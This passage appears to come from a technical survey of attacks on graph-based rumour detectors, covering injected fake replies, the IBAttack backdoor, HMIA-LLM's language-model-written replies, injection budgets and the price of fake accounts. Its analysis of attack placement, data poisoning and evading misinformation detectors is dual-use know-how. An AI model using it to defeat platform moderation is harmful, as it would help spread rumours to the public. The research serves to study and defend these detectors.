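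Another rule in use has each message take a plain average over itself and its neighbours. The weights in the eight-reply thread are then 0.76 under the source post and 0.73 under a reply. Ma and colleagues analyse this rule. They use the same column sum to pick which existing nodes to alter in a larger graph, and prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the sum is proportional to a first-order estimate of the expected rise in the loss. An attacker can compute the sum from the links alone, without the model's weights.

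The GCN result may seem to conflict with *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021), an attack that adds links between existing nodes. *Structack* shows that in a GCN without activation functions, a node's influence on its neighbour shrinks as either of them gains links. In its experiments on five datasets, adding links between nodes with few existing links lowered accuracy more than adding them between well-connected ones. That seems to favour answering an obscure reply, and in the table such a reply does take in more of the injected content than the busy source post, 0.340 against 0.134. But the source post passes some of that content on to eight other messages, and a readout that covers the whole thread collects all of it. *Structack* targets the classification of single nodes, which involves no such readout, and it adds its links before training.

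So two placements with equal totals can also have different effects. The content stays concentrated in two messages when it is added under a reply, but much of it spreads thinly over the thread when it is added under the source post. An average or a sum treats the two cases alike, while a maximum readout would favour concentration. The activation function, which the example leaves out, can also make the effects differ. With ReLU, pushing a feature down has no effect on a message where it is already zero, and a small push in many messages may achieve more or less than a large push in one.

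### What direction and attention change

BiGCN's directed links change the effect of an injected reply. In its top-down network, content moves only from a message to its responses, so an injected reply that nobody answers doesn't change the vectors of the genuine messages. Within that network, the reply affects the verdict only by entering the average.

In the bottom-up network, content moves the other way. If we apply Bian and colleagues' normalisation to the directed version of our eight-reply thread, the injected message has a total weight of 1.35 under the source post and 2.23 under a reply. A reply without responses had only its own content before, so it takes in much of the new message. The source post already has eight replies, so it takes in the new one with a weight of only $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$.

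BiGCN's copies of the source post, however, give an attacker a reason to reply to that post directly. Averaging identical copies leaves them unchanged, so in the bottom-up network the second copy, which includes the direct replies and nothing deeper, reaches the classifier as it is. An injected message enters this copy only if it replies to the source post. Even then, it is one of nine direct replies in the copy, and in a popular thread it would be one of hundreds. Whether the copy outweighs the difference between 1.35 and 2.23 depends on the weights the classifier has learned, so counting links isn't enough to determine where to attack BiGCN.

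HMIA-LLM, the language model attack from the previous section, tends to target well connected messages. This would work well against a detector that uses plain sums. If real threads resemble the example, it should make little difference against an undirected GCN. Against BiGCN, it could help or hurt the attack.

Attention makes the link weights depend on content as well. A GAT scores each neighbour and converts the scores into weights that add up to one, so two replies in the same position can have different effects on the message above them. The detector may have learned to give a reply like the attacker's almost no weight or most of the weight. Even a reply with low attention can still affect the prediction, because the weights apply only to links and a plain average readout counts the reply's own vector in full.

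### Content against position in IBAttack

These examples show how much influence a message can have, but not what happens in a trained detector. The clearest published comparison on that question comes from IBAttack, the backdoor attack by Jin and colleagues. Its trigger is a set of new replies, each attached to a different existing message, and the experiments randomise either the replies' positions or their content.

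The attacker first trains a surrogate detector on clean data. They then train a small neural network, the feature generator, which takes the feature vector of an existing message and produces a vector for the reply to it. The generator's loss has two parts. One is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} = \log f_{\theta^*}(G_{g_t})_{y} - \log f_{\theta^*}(G_{g_t})_{y_t},$$

where $G_{g_t}$ is the thread with the trigger added, $y$ is its true label and $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants. Making this small shifts the surrogate's verdict from $y$ to $y_t$. The other part penalises a reply whose vector is too unlike that of the message it answers, to make the trigger harder to notice.

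With the generator ready, the attacker picks 5% of the training threads that don't already have the target label $y_t$ (about 25 threads in Twitter16). To each thread, the attacker adds replies equal to 10% of its messages, then changes its label to $y_t$. The platform unknowingly trains its detector on this data. At test time, the attacker adds replies equal to 20% of a thread's messages, or about 50 replies in an average Twitter16 thread and 6 in an average PHEME thread.

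To choose where to add replies, the attack gives each existing message a score that rises with how well connected it is and how similar it is to the source post, then picks the messages with the highest scores. This is a little confusing, because Jin and colleagues argue that messages with few links, and messages unlike the source post, are easier to exploit.

The table gives the attack success rate against a GCN, in per cent.

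| Version | Twitter16 | Twitter15 | PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100 | 99.89 | 99.33 |
| Random positions | 98.02 | 95.38 | 98.90 |
| Random features | 0.14 | 1.62 | 0.50 |

Using random positions weakens the attack by 0.4 to 4.5 percentage points, while using random features stops it from working. Jin and colleagues also compared four ways of ranking positions. On each dataset, the best and worst differed by at most about two points, which is only two or three threads on a test set as small as Twitter16's.

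This agrees with the GCN arithmetic above, but it is weaker evidence against position than it looks. The random-position version already succeeds almost every time, so good positions have very little room to improve it. They might matter more if the attacker could add only a few messages. (On Twitter15, moreover, the label the attacker forces is "false rumour". The 99.89% there shows control over the verdict, but it doesn't show a rumour escaping detection.)

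Random features fail because they make the injected replies resemble messages already in the thread. Each injected reply gets the features of another message from the same thread, so in the averaging example it would score about +0.3, and no number of such replies would push the mean below zero. The detector also can't learn anything from these replies in the altered training threads, because no pattern in their features distinguishes them from ordinary replies.

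Most of the other detectors Jin and colleagues tested were about as vulnerable as the GCN. The attack's success rate was 100% against BiGCN on both Twitter datasets and above 99% against EBGCN on all three datasets. The rate against GraphSAGE, another common GNN, was slightly lower on the Twitter data, at 96.97% on Twitter16 and 95.60% on Twitter15. The rate against GAT was much lower, at 68.34% on Twitter16 and 86.14% on Twitter15. Jin and colleagues suggest that GAT's attention tends to give small weights to messages at the edge of the graph, where injected replies always sit. That is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the attack succeeded against GAT in 99.50% of trials on PHEME. They attribute the high rates on PHEME to its having only two classes. PHEME's shorter threads, which average 31 messages against more than 220 in the Twitter datasets, could also matter, though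 the attack scales its number of replies to the size of the thread.

### Why a backdoor result need not hold for evasion

A backdoor attacker influences the detector's weights, so by the time they use the trigger, the detector may give a very large score to a kind of message it would otherwise have treated as unremarkable. An evasion attacker has to work with whatever the detector learned from honest data. In the averaging example, the backdoor attacker can change a message's score from −0.9 to −5. 20% extra messages are then more than enough, whereas at −0.9 the attacker would need a third extra.

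Two of Jin and colleagues' results suggest that training is important. The attack's success rate rose with the share of training threads they altered. Larger triggers raised the success rate at test time but lowered it when used in training. Perhaps a detector that learns from small triggers has to become more sensitive to each injected message.

The weak effect of position may not carry over either. Once a detector has learned to react strongly to certain features, they can affect its prediction through the readout from anywhere in the thread. Without that training, an attacker may depend more on changing the vectors of genuine messages, so the aggregation rule and the position could matter more than they do for IBAttack.

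In the evasion tests by Zhang and colleagues, BiGCN was both surrogate and target, and the attacker could add up to 50 replies per thread. BiGCN still classified 76% of Twitter threads and 65% of Weibo threads correctly. Because the datasets and measures differ, the gap between these figures and IBAttack's 100% doesn't show how much the backdoor adds. HMIA-LLM also has to produce text, whereas IBAttack's replies are feature vectors, and Jin and colleagues leave turning them into sentences to future work.

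Jin and colleagues varied the share of altered training threads from 1% to 7%. A run at 0% would show how much of the attack's success comes from the added replies themselves rather than from the altered training data. The generator already learns to flip the predictions of a surrogate model trained on clean data, so somebody could add its replies to threads and test a detector trained only on unaltered ones.

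## What does the injection budget limit?

Papers measure the injection budget in different units. Zhang and colleagues allow 50 messages in every thread, a setting they take from Luo and colleagues. Jin and colleagues set the budget as a share of the thread's existing size, 20% at test time. In the user-post sharing graph, Wang and colleagues limit how many accounts the attacker controls and how many links they add. Research on text classifiers often limits queries instead, which are the times an attacker may submit text and see the result.

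These units don't convert into one another. An attacker could add three replies to our seven-message tap water thread, or to a thread of 1,000 messages.

| Attack | Messages | Share of thread | Accounts | Links | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account posts all three, and the attacker checks the verdict after each | 3 | 43% | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Three accounts post one each, with no checks | 3 | 43% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
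| One account posts all three, each chosen by greedy search | 3 | 43% | 1 | 3 | 480 |
| As in the first row, in the thread of 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The greedy attacker has 20 candidate texts, as before, and uses 140, 160 and 180 queries in its three rounds. All four attacks fit within a budget of three messages, but a limit of 50 queries would rule out the greedy search, and a limit of one account would rule out the attack in the second row.

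In a tree, limiting messages is the same as limiting links, because each reply adds exactly one link. Jin and colleagues write their limit as a number of changed entries in the table of links. In other graphs, the number of links depends on how the detector builds the graph, which a black-box attacker doesn't know, as Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors*. One detector might link accounts to the posts they share, while another links two posts whenever the same account shared both. If an account that has already shared 30 posts shares one more, it adds one link to the first graph and 30 to the second. A budget of ten links would allow that share against the first detector but not the second, even though the attacker's action on the platform is the same.

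A per-thread budget also doesn't limit the total number of messages across threads. At 50 messages per thread, an attacker protecting 100 rumours may write 5,000. A backdoor attacker has to plant some messages in the training data before attacking at test time. On Twitter16, Jin and colleagues' attacker plants about 25 replies in each of about 25 training threads, or roughly 600 messages.

### Fifty messages in a short thread and a long one

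The table shows how many messages each budget allows in the smallest, average and largest threads of the datasets. Zhang and colleagues use the first two datasets, and Jin and colleagues use the other three.

| Dataset | Budget | Smallest thread | Mean size | Largest thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 50 messages | 10, plus 50 (500%) | 1,111, plus 50 (4.5%) | 62,827, plus 50 (0.08%) |
| Weibo | 50 messages | 10, plus 50 (500%) | 816, plus 50 (6.1%) | 59,318, plus 50 (0.08%) |
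| Twitter16 | 20% | 81, plus 16 | 251, plus 50 | 2,765, plus 553 |
| Twitter15 | 20% | 55, plus 11 | 223, plus 45 | 1,768, plus 354 |
| PHEME | 20% | 1, plus 0 | 31, plus 6 | 345, plus 69 |

In an average Twitter16 thread, the two rules happen to allow the same number of messages. But in a thread of ten messages, a budget of 50 lets the attacker write 50 of the 60 messages the detector reads.

In the averaging example from the previous section, a budget of 50 injected messages was enough only in threads of fewer than 150 messages. A budget of 20% would not be enough there at any thread length. A fixed budget therefore leaves short threads more exposed than long ones, whereas thread length makes no difference when the budget is a percentage.

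Jin and colleagues chose a percentage because earlier graph backdoors add a trigger of fixed size, which suits propagation trees poorly when their sizes vary widely. They tried triggers from 5% to 20% and settled on 10% for the training threads. One reason was that a GAT trained with larger triggers lost more than two percentage points of accuracy on ordinary threads, which could alert the platform.

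For a fixed budget, the mean thread size is a poor guide to how much the attacker can do, because a few enormous threads pull it up. The largest of the 992 threads in Zhang and colleagues' Twitter data holds 5.7% of all the messages. In a hypothetical set of ten threads, nine have 100 messages and the tenth has 7,260, so the mean is 816, as on Weibo. A budget of 50 messages per thread is 6.1% of that mean, but it lets the attacker add 50% to nine of the threads, and the average increase across all ten is 45%.

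Accuracy under attack counts every thread once, so the nine short threads would almost entirely determine the result. Zhang and colleagues report the mean, largest and smallest thread sizes but no median, and they give one accuracy for each dataset, not separate figures for short and long threads. If most of the flips happened in threads with fewer than 150 messages, the reported accuracy would mean that the detector was easy to fool on short threads and fairly safe on long ones.

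There is also some doubt that the 1,111 messages in the average Twitter "thread" form a thread. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2017 paper behind Twitter15 and Twitter16 as their source, but their counts of 498 rumours and 494 non-rumours match a 2016 Twitter dataset described in a survey, *Automatic Rumor Detection on Microblogs* (2018). That dataset's creators took keywords for each event from the fact-checking site Snopes and searched Twitter for related posts. *Call Attention to Rumors* (2017) uses nearly the same data, with an average of 1,051 posts per event after some tweets had disappeared, and classifies the pooled posts about an event. Posts found by a keyword search need not be replies to one another, so the reply trees may be much smaller than 1,111 messages, and 50 injections may be a much larger share of them.

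The Weibo figures are probably safer to rely on, because *CED* (Song, Tu and colleagues, 2018), which extended the Weibo dataset, treats each item as one post with its reposts. However, *Call Attention to Rumors* mentions keyword searches for Weibo too.

Ordinary conversations are shorter still. *Towards Detecting Rumours in Social Media* (2015) describes a set of Twitter conversations in which even heavily retweeted posts averaged only 20.8 replies, so 50 fake replies would outnumber the genuine ones by more than two to one. This count excludes retweets, which some propagation trees include. Benchmarks probably over-represent large threads, since their creators normally select influential posts, according to *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (2022).

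### When the detector reads the thread

The sizes in the table are for finished threads. Zhang and colleagues' Twitter threads last 1,583 hours (about 66 days) on average, and their Weibo threads last 2,461 hours (about 103 days). A platform that waited this long would judge the post after most readers had seen it.

Detectors designed to decide early use far fewer messages. Song and colleagues' model processes the reposts in order and classifies the post as soon as its probability for either class passes a threshold. It classified more than 60% of posts from less than 10% of their reposts. A tenth of the average Weibo thread is about 82 messages, so an attacker with a budget of 50 could increase that number by 61%. In the averaging example, 28 injected messages would flip the classification of a thread of 82, compared with 273 for the full 816.

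A detector is also less reliable when it has read only a few posts. The model in *Call Attention to Rumors* had a precision of 74% on Twitter and 72% on Weibo after reading the first 10% of posts, compared with 89% and 87% after reading all of them. An attacker who acts early has fewer messages to outweigh and, if lower precision goes with less confident predictions, can flip the prediction with a smaller change to the detector's score.

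On the other hand, the attacker has to act fast. In that experiment, the first 10% of posts took an average of 20.5 hours to arrive, but a model like Song and colleagues' may classify the thread sooner, and replies that arrive afterwards have no effect. Early classification can also help the attacker, because genuine denials will come too late if a few early fakes have already produced a confident "non-rumour" result. A platform could protect itself by rechecking the thread as it grows. As the number of genuine messages rises from 82 to 816, the attacker's 50 fall from 61% of that number to 6%, so the attacker would have to keep adding more.

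All of this assumes that the responses matter to an early verdict, which BiGCN's good early results give some reason to doubt.

### What the one-parent rule leaves open

Zhang and colleagues write that "this constraint" keeps the attack inconspicuous, but it isn't clear whether they mean the budget or the one-parent rule (an in-degree of 1, in their terms). The one-parent rule can't do much to hide an attack, because it excludes only what a real platform wouldn't permit anyway.

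The injection budget allows fifty fake replies directly under the source post. It also allows a chain of fifty in which each fake answers the one before it, although such a chain would look bizarre in a real thread, where few direct replies get any reply.

A limit on out-degree, the number of responses a message receives, would actually restrict the attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the attack, each injected message goes to the existing message with the highest influence score:

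$$I_{x_u} = \sqrt{d_{x_u}\,d_{x_v}}, \qquad x_v \in \mathcal{N}(x_u)\cup\{x_u\}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of links a message has and $\mathcal{N}(x_u)$ is the set of its neighbours. Each fake reply adds a link to the chosen message, which raises that message's score further. Read literally, the rule therefore attaches all 50 fake replies to the same message, usually the source post. If no message could receive more than five fake replies, the attacker would have to spread the 50 over at least ten messages.

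How much a limit on injected replies per message would weaken an attack depends on the detector's aggregation rule. Jin and colleagues' attack would satisfy even a limit of one, because it attaches at most one trigger reply to any message.

Another possible limit would forbid fake messages from replying to each other. The one-parent rule permits such replies. Under the tap water claim, for example, one fake account could ask whether anybody has had the water tested, and a second could answer that a laboratory found nothing wrong. If an attacker posts three replies one after another and each may answer any earlier message, the seven-message thread offers 7 × 8 × 9 = 504 arrangements. Forbidding fakes from answering fakes reduces these to 343. The limit would constrain only an attacker who wanted to stage conversations. It would not affect either of the two attacks, since both attach their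 messages to genuine ones.

The conditions don't limit the number of accounts either, so one account could write all 50 replies. BiGCN uses only the text and the links, so it wouldn't detect this, but the platform knows which account wrote each message.

### The verdicts an attacker has to see

Zhang and colleagues' attacker stops at the first "non-rumour" verdict, so it needs to check the verdict after every addition, up to 50 times per thread. These checks don't count towards Δ.

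Checking the verdict after each fake reply can also increase the number of successes. A verdict might flip after the twentieth reply and flip back after the thirtieth. An attacker who checks can stop at 20 and count the thread as a success, while one who can't check posts all 50 and must accept the final verdict. Accuracy under attack could therefore be higher without the checks, though the difference may be small if nearly every fake reply pushes the prediction the same way. Running the attack to the end of the budget on every thread would measure the difference.

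An attacker could run the checks privately on a surrogate model, as often as they like, but would learn only when the surrogate's verdict flips. Luo and colleagues object to such attacks because they depend on choosing a suitable surrogate, which Luo and colleagues consider impractical. Their black-box attack needs no surrogate, but it does need the target's output. On a live platform, testing a reply on the target would mean posting it, so the greedy search's 480 queries would require 480 public replies.

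Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, let the attacker query the classifier at most 50 times per text. Their attack, TREPAT, rewrites the text under examination instead of adding replies to it. A language model rephrases the text piece by piece, and the attacker submits altered versions until the classifier changes its decision. They chose 50 because estimates of how much a user may post on social media range from 10 to 100 items a day.

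The next table shows how often two methods changed a BERT classifier's prediction within 50 queries. BERT-ATTACK is an older method that replaces individual words. The TREPAT column shows results for a simple version of TREPAT that uses the language model's rephrasings whole.

| Text | Average length in words | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, simple version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked for propaganda | 24 | 35% | 56% |
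| Claims with evidence | 41 | 31% | 64% |
| Twitter threads checked for rumours | 320 | 5% | 17% |
| News articles | 709 | 0% | 30% |

BERT-ATTACK first removes words one at a time to see which matter, and in a long text this alone can exhaust the 50 queries. On the news articles, it used all 50 every time and never succeeded. TREPAT also did worst on the Twitter threads. When Przybyła and colleagues repeated the comparison with 250 queries, a method designed for unlimited querying did best, so the ranking of the attacks depends on the query budget.

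These percentages aren't estimates for message injection, because the classifiers read plain text and the attacker rewrites it. The setting also favours the attacker in one way, because the search uses the classifier's numerical score, such as "27% credible", while an ordinary user would see only whether the platform had accepted the post. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge this and say they kept the score deliberately, partly to avoid building a tool that attackers could use directly.

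### What fifty replies would cost

Rate limits connect messages to accounts and time. If an attacker has $a$ accounts, each of which can post $r$ messages a day, then in $t$ days they can add at most

$$k = a\,r\,t$$

messages. At the lower estimate of ten posts a day, one account needs five days for 50 replies, and five accounts need one day. The 553 replies that a 20% budget allows in the largest Twitter16 thread would take 56 accounts if the attacker wanted to finish within a day. At 100 posts a day, six accounts would do. A platform that limited how often one account may reply in the same thread would push these numbers up.

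Accounts are cheap to register. Most platforms verify a new account by sending a code to a phone number, and sellers offer these verifications for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks their prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. One verification typically costs around 50 cents, according to the index's *Methodology*, and the index's averages give more weight to offers with more verifications in stock.

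The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that, in the year to July 2025, verifying an account cost an average across platforms of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. The global average for X was $0.10. At that price, verifying fifty new accounts on X, one for each reply, would cost about $5. Fifty verifications at Japan's cross-platform average would cost about $247.

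A working account costs more if the buyer has to pay for failed verifications. In the researchers' tests with US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large supplier and more than 90% with another. At the 21% rate, each working account would cost almost five times as much. Even at almost five times the average price for X, fifty accounts would cost less than $25.

Attackers can also buy finished comments. The index cites a 2022 estimate that €10 buys about 200, or 5 cents each. These comments are presumably generic, so an attacker who needs particular wording under a particular message may have to pay more or write it themselves.

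Money therefore doesn't explain a limit of 50 messages, at least for an attacker who can use brand-new accounts. The prices cover only account verification, not the time needed to age an account or give it a believable posting history. That time matters more for fake shares, where Wang and colleagues set different budgets for different types of account. The platform may also remove a new account, or hide its replies, before the detector reads the thread. A price per surviving reply would better measure what an attacker can afford, but the index doesn't track how long accounts last.

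## How are fake replies chosen, and how often do they work?

Le, Wang and Lee (2020), in *MALCOM*, described what they call the first attack on neural fake news detectors through comments. Malcom is a text generator that takes a news article and writes comments on it, one word at a time. It is first trained on real comments. A second network, trained to distinguish Malcom's comments from real ones, pushes it towards natural writing, and another loss keeps the comments close to the articles' headlines. A fake news detector supplies the attack loss, which falls as the detector's output moves towards the verdict the attacker wants. A gradient can't pass through the choice of a word, so during training Malcom uses a smooth approximation of that choice.

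On average, Malcom's comments made five detectors classify articles as real 94% of the time when the attacker knew the model, and 90% when the attacker had to prepare the comments on a surrogate model. Le and colleagues assumed that the surrogate and the target had the same training data, which helps the attacker. Several of the targets were also weak before the attack, with 61% to 77% accuracy. All five detectors process an article's comments as text rather than as a graph, so the attacker only had to append new comments, without choosing where to place them in a tree.

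### The HMIA-LLM loop

HMIA-LLM needs no training, because a general-purpose language model writes the replies. Zhang and colleagues, who re-ran the attack with the settings of Luo and colleagues, describe a loop for each rumour thread:

1. The language model reads the source post and drafts a reply. It was gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model.
2. The attacker measures how similar the draft is to the source post. If the similarity exceeds 0.35, the language model gets the figure back and writes a new draft.
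3. The attacker attaches the accepted reply to the message with the highest influence score.
4. The detector classifies the thread. The loop ends if the verdict is "non-rumour" or the attacker has used up the budget of 50 replies, and otherwise returns to the first step.

Step 2 uses the cosine similarity of the two messages' feature vectors. Step 3 uses the influence score from the previous section, which multiplies a message's link count by a neighbour's, or by its own, and takes the square root.

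We can try the threshold on the genuine replies in our tap water thread, using plain word counts as features. Message 4, "I live here, the water is safe to drink", shares six words with the source post and has a similarity of 0.71, so it would fail as a draft. Message 3, "The water company denies it", shares only "the" and "water", and passes at 0.32. "Who says so?" has a similarity of zero. Ordinary replies can therefore pass the threshold, at least with these features. A reply's stance doesn't affect whether it passes, so a reply that endorsed the claim in the claim's own words would fail just as message 4 does.

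The influence score uses link counts, which are four for the source post and two each for messages 2 and 6. The source post scores $\sqrt{4\cdot4}=4$ when paired with itself, and message 2 scores $\sqrt{2\cdot4}\approx2.8$ when paired with the source post. The formula doesn't specify which neighbour to use. If the attacker takes the largest value, the message with the most links always scores highest, since no pair can score higher than the larger of its two link counts. This choice may not matter much, as the arithmetic for the GCN suggested.

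Two details of the published description need interpretation. Zhang and colleagues apply the threshold to root-centric homophily, which they define as an average over the whole thread. But one reply can change the average of an 816-message thread by only about 0.001, so redrafting it would hardly ever bring a high average down to 0.35. The redrafting loop makes sense only if the threshold applies to the draft alone. The similarity also depends on the detector's encoding of the text, which a black-box attacker doesn't know. Such an attacker would have to measure similarity with another encoder, which may not agree with the detector's.

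Zhang and colleagues say that the attack works because dissimilar replies disrupt the thread's homophily. That explains why the detector's input becomes unusual, but not why the verdict should move towards "non-rumour" in particular. Malcom learned which comments produced the intended verdict, whereas the language model in HMIA-LLM gets feedback only on similarity.

This also suggests that a newer language model might not flip many more verdicts. It would write more natural replies, but low similarity is easy to achieve, and gpt-3.5-turbo could presumably do so already. An attacker who could get the detector's scores would probably gain more by using them as feedback for the language model.

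### How often it works

Luo and colleagues tested HMIA-LLM on three rumour datasets against four detectors, compared it with three other attacks, and concluded that it was effective. Zhang and colleagues re-ran it against BiGCN, GACL and GARD on Twitter and Weibo. They measured how far accuracy falls but did not compare HMIA-LLM with other attacks, so their results don't show how much the similarity threshold or the influence score contributes.

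The accuracies understate what happens to rumours. The attacker adds replies only to rumour threads, and these make up about half of each dataset. If Zhang and colleagues computed accuracy over the whole test set, the other half stays as it was, and the share of rumours that the attack flips is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{share of rumours in the test set}}.$$

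Rumours are 50.2% of the Twitter threads and 49.6% of the Weibo threads. If the test sets have the same proportions, BiGCN's fall of 26.8 percentage points on Weibo means that the attack flipped 0.268/0.496, or 54%, of the rumours. In the table, the attacker prepares the replies on the same kind of detector as the target, and the target has no defence.

| Detector | Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Rumours flipped (estimate) |
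|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGCN | Twitter | 0.898 | 0.760 | 27% |
| BiGCN | Weibo | 0.914 | 0.646 | 54% |
| GACL | Twitter | 0.875 | 0.535 | 68% |
| GACL | Weibo | 0.920 | 0.493 | 86% |
| GARD | Twitter | 0.892 | 0.685 | 41% |
| GARD | Weibo | 0.931 | 0.719 | 43% |

After the attack, GACL's accuracy on Weibo is 0.493, but it catches only an estimated 6% of rumours, so it is almost useless to a platform that wants to find them. The estimate assumes that GACL was equally accurate on both classes before the attack. If so, it still classifies 92% of non-rumours correctly, which contributes 0.464 to the accuracy and leaves 0.029 from rumours.

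The estimate assumes that the accuracy covers the whole test set. If it covered only rumours, GACL would still catch 49% of them. The published figures fit the assumption better, because no undefended accuracy falls below 0.49 for any combination of surrogate, target and dataset. Accuracy over the whole test set should stop falling at about that level if half of the threads are untouched, whereas accuracy on rumours alone could go lower.

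GACL does worst on both datasets, which is a little surprising because it was designed with added and deleted comments in mind. Being robust to random changes evidently didn't make it robust to these replies. BiGCN resists the attack best on Twitter, and GARD does on Weibo.

### Replies prepared on a different detector

An attacker who can't test replies on the target may prepare them on a surrogate and hope that they transfer. In the re-run, the surrogate presumably provides both the feature vectors for the similarity check and the verdict that ends the loop. The target then classifies the finished thread. Converting the accuracies as before gives these shares of flipped rumours, in per cent:

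| Target | Twitter, BiGCN surrogate | Twitter, GACL surrogate | Twitter, GARD surrogate | Weibo, BiGCN surrogate | Weibo, GACL surrogate | Weibo, GARD surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGCN | 27 | 11 | 24 | 54 | 68 | 70 |
| GACL | 55 | 68 | 67 | 34 | 86 | 84 |
| GARD | 49 | 46 | 41 | 3 | 7 | 43 |

Small differences in this table mean little. GACL's accuracy on unaltered Twitter threads varies from 0.875 to 0.904 between runs. A difference that large in one accuracy would change a flipped share by about six percentage points. Zhang and colleagues give one figure per combination and no error bars.

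The larger differences are harder to dismiss. Replies prepared on BiGCN almost completely fail against GARD on Weibo, lowering its accuracy only from 0.926 to 0.910, while replies prepared on GARD flip BiGCN's classification of 70% of rumours. An attacker who knew only that the target was some GNN could therefore have anything from near-total success to almost none on Weibo. This supports the complaint by Luo and colleagues that surrogate-based attacks depend on a lucky choice of surrogate.

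Stopping the loop too early may contribute to the failure, but it can't be the main reason. If BiGCN flips after three replies, the thread gets no more, even if GARD would have needed 20. But BiGCN initially classified about 91% of rumours correctly, assuming again that it was equally accurate on both classes, and the attack flipped 54%. The remaining 37% must have received all 50 replies without flipping BiGCN. If 50 of these replies were enough to flip GARD, its flipped share should be well above 3%.

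The text of the replies probably matters more. If Zhang and colleagues kept the original papers' encodings (word weights for BiGCN and BERT for GARD), a draft can pass the threshold on BiGCN by avoiding the source post's vocabulary, even if it means much the same thing. Its BERT encoding may still be similar to the post's. A draft whose BERT encoding differs from the post's will often use different words as well. Replies would then transfer much better from GARD to BiGCN than the other way round, as they do on Weibo.

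The success rates also suggest that the texts differ between runs. When BiGCN serves as its own surrogate, the attacker stops at the first flip, so a thread counts as a success if any number of replies up to 50 flips it. With a different surrogate, the attacker tries only one number of replies per thread on BiGCN. If the texts and the detector were identical, the second attacker could never do better. Yet on Weibo, two other surrogates succeed 70% and 68% of the time, against 54% for BiGCN. Chance differences in training might explain part of that gap, but a stricter similarity check on the replies would explain it more naturally. On Twitter, however, BiGCN's replies flip 49% of GARD's rumours and GARD's own flip 41%, so the encoding can't be the only cause.

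The transfer results also suggest that the fake replies push GACL consistently towards "non-rumour". When the replies are chosen using GARD as the surrogate, without checking GACL's output, 84% of the Weibo rumours still flip. We'd expect something closer to half if the replies only scrambled GACL's input. Tests with other kinds of unusual reply would be needed to tell whether GACL associates dissimilar replies with honest discussion or labels any unfamiliar input "non-rumour".

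### From an ideal vector to a real sentence

HMIA-LLM starts with sentences and uses whatever vectors they produce. Many other graph attacks, including the backdoor attack IBAttack, start with the vector. How much less effective would such an attack be if someone had to write text to match the vector?

*Navigating the Black Box* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives some figures, though for Amazon products rather than rumours. Each node in its graphs is a product with a text description, and links join products that customers often buy or view together. A GNN sorts the products into categories, and the attacker adds fake products to make it misclassify a chosen product. Each fake has a single link, like a reply in a tree. One graph contains history books, with descriptions averaging 228 words, and the other contains fitness products, with titles averaging 22 words. The table shows the attack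 success rate against a GCN, in per cent.

| Attack | What the attacker writes | Books, 5 fakes | Books, 20 fakes | Fitness, 5 fakes | Fitness, 20 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | feature vectors | 40.4 | 42.7 | 39.0 | 41.3 |
| WTGIA | text that follows word-frequency vectors | 16.6 | 20.0 | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| RandLLM | random text on the right subject | 25.6 | 36.7 | 32.9 | 42.3 |
| ATAG-LLM | text chosen for low similarity | 25.1 | 36.2 | 73.2 | 91.1 |

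WTGIA is built on TDGIA and uses a language model to turn a list of words into readable text. With five fakes, its success rate is less than half of TDGIA's on books and less than a quarter on fitness products. Readable text has to contain words that aren't in the ideal vector, and the language model may leave out some that are. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the readable text reduces success, because WTGIA optimises word frequencies while the target encodes text with BERT. Even a perfect match to the word list wouldn't give the attacker full control over the target's input.

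ATAG-LLM, the attack that Lyu and colleagues propose, avoids the ideal vector. A language model writes six candidate texts for each fake, following three different strategies, and the attacker keeps the one with the lowest value of

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{sim}(v_o,v_a)+\lambda\sum_{v_i\in\mathcal{N}_o^k} w_i\,\mathrm{sim}(v_i,v_a),$$

where $v_o$ is the target product, $v_a$ the fake one, $\mathcal{N}_o^k$ the target's neighbourhood and $w_i$ the importance of each neighbour. The attacker estimates $w_i$ from a surrogate trained on a few labels. With $\lambda=0.1$, the target itself gets most of the weight, so this is close to HMIA-LLM's comparison with the source post. The main differences are that the attacker picks the best of several drafts, instead of the first one below a fixed threshold, and that some of the strategies show the language model examples of similar and dissimilar texts.

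On fitness products, ATAG-LLM does much better than TDGIA, even though TDGIA can use any vector, so text-based attacks aren't always weaker. TDGIA depends on a surrogate model, which in these tests was trained on few labels. A vector that is ideal against a poor surrogate may be mediocre against the real target. In the same paper, Lyu and colleagues show that both TDGIA and WTGIA are considerably less successful when the surrogate is trained on different data from the target.

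On books, choosing texts carefully with ATAG-LLM gains nothing over RandLLM, which writes anything on the subject. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a language model can drift away from the target by itself when it writes long descriptions, but not short ones. Replies on social media are closer in length to the product titles, so careful selection looks more worthwhile there. But given the result for books, a re-run of HMIA-LLM should include random on-topic replies, because without them we don't know whether the 0.35 threshold helps.

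An attack may also weaken if the fake nodes are too dissimilar to the target. When Lyu and colleagues gave fake nodes random vectors and attacked a GNN designed to resist dissimilar neighbours, success fell sharply once similarity dropped below a certain level. When they copied texts from existing products instead, the attack kept getting stronger as similarity fell. Perhaps real texts about related products never get as far from the target as random vectors can. If so, having to write real text would limit attackers but also keep them from making the fake nodes too dissimilar.

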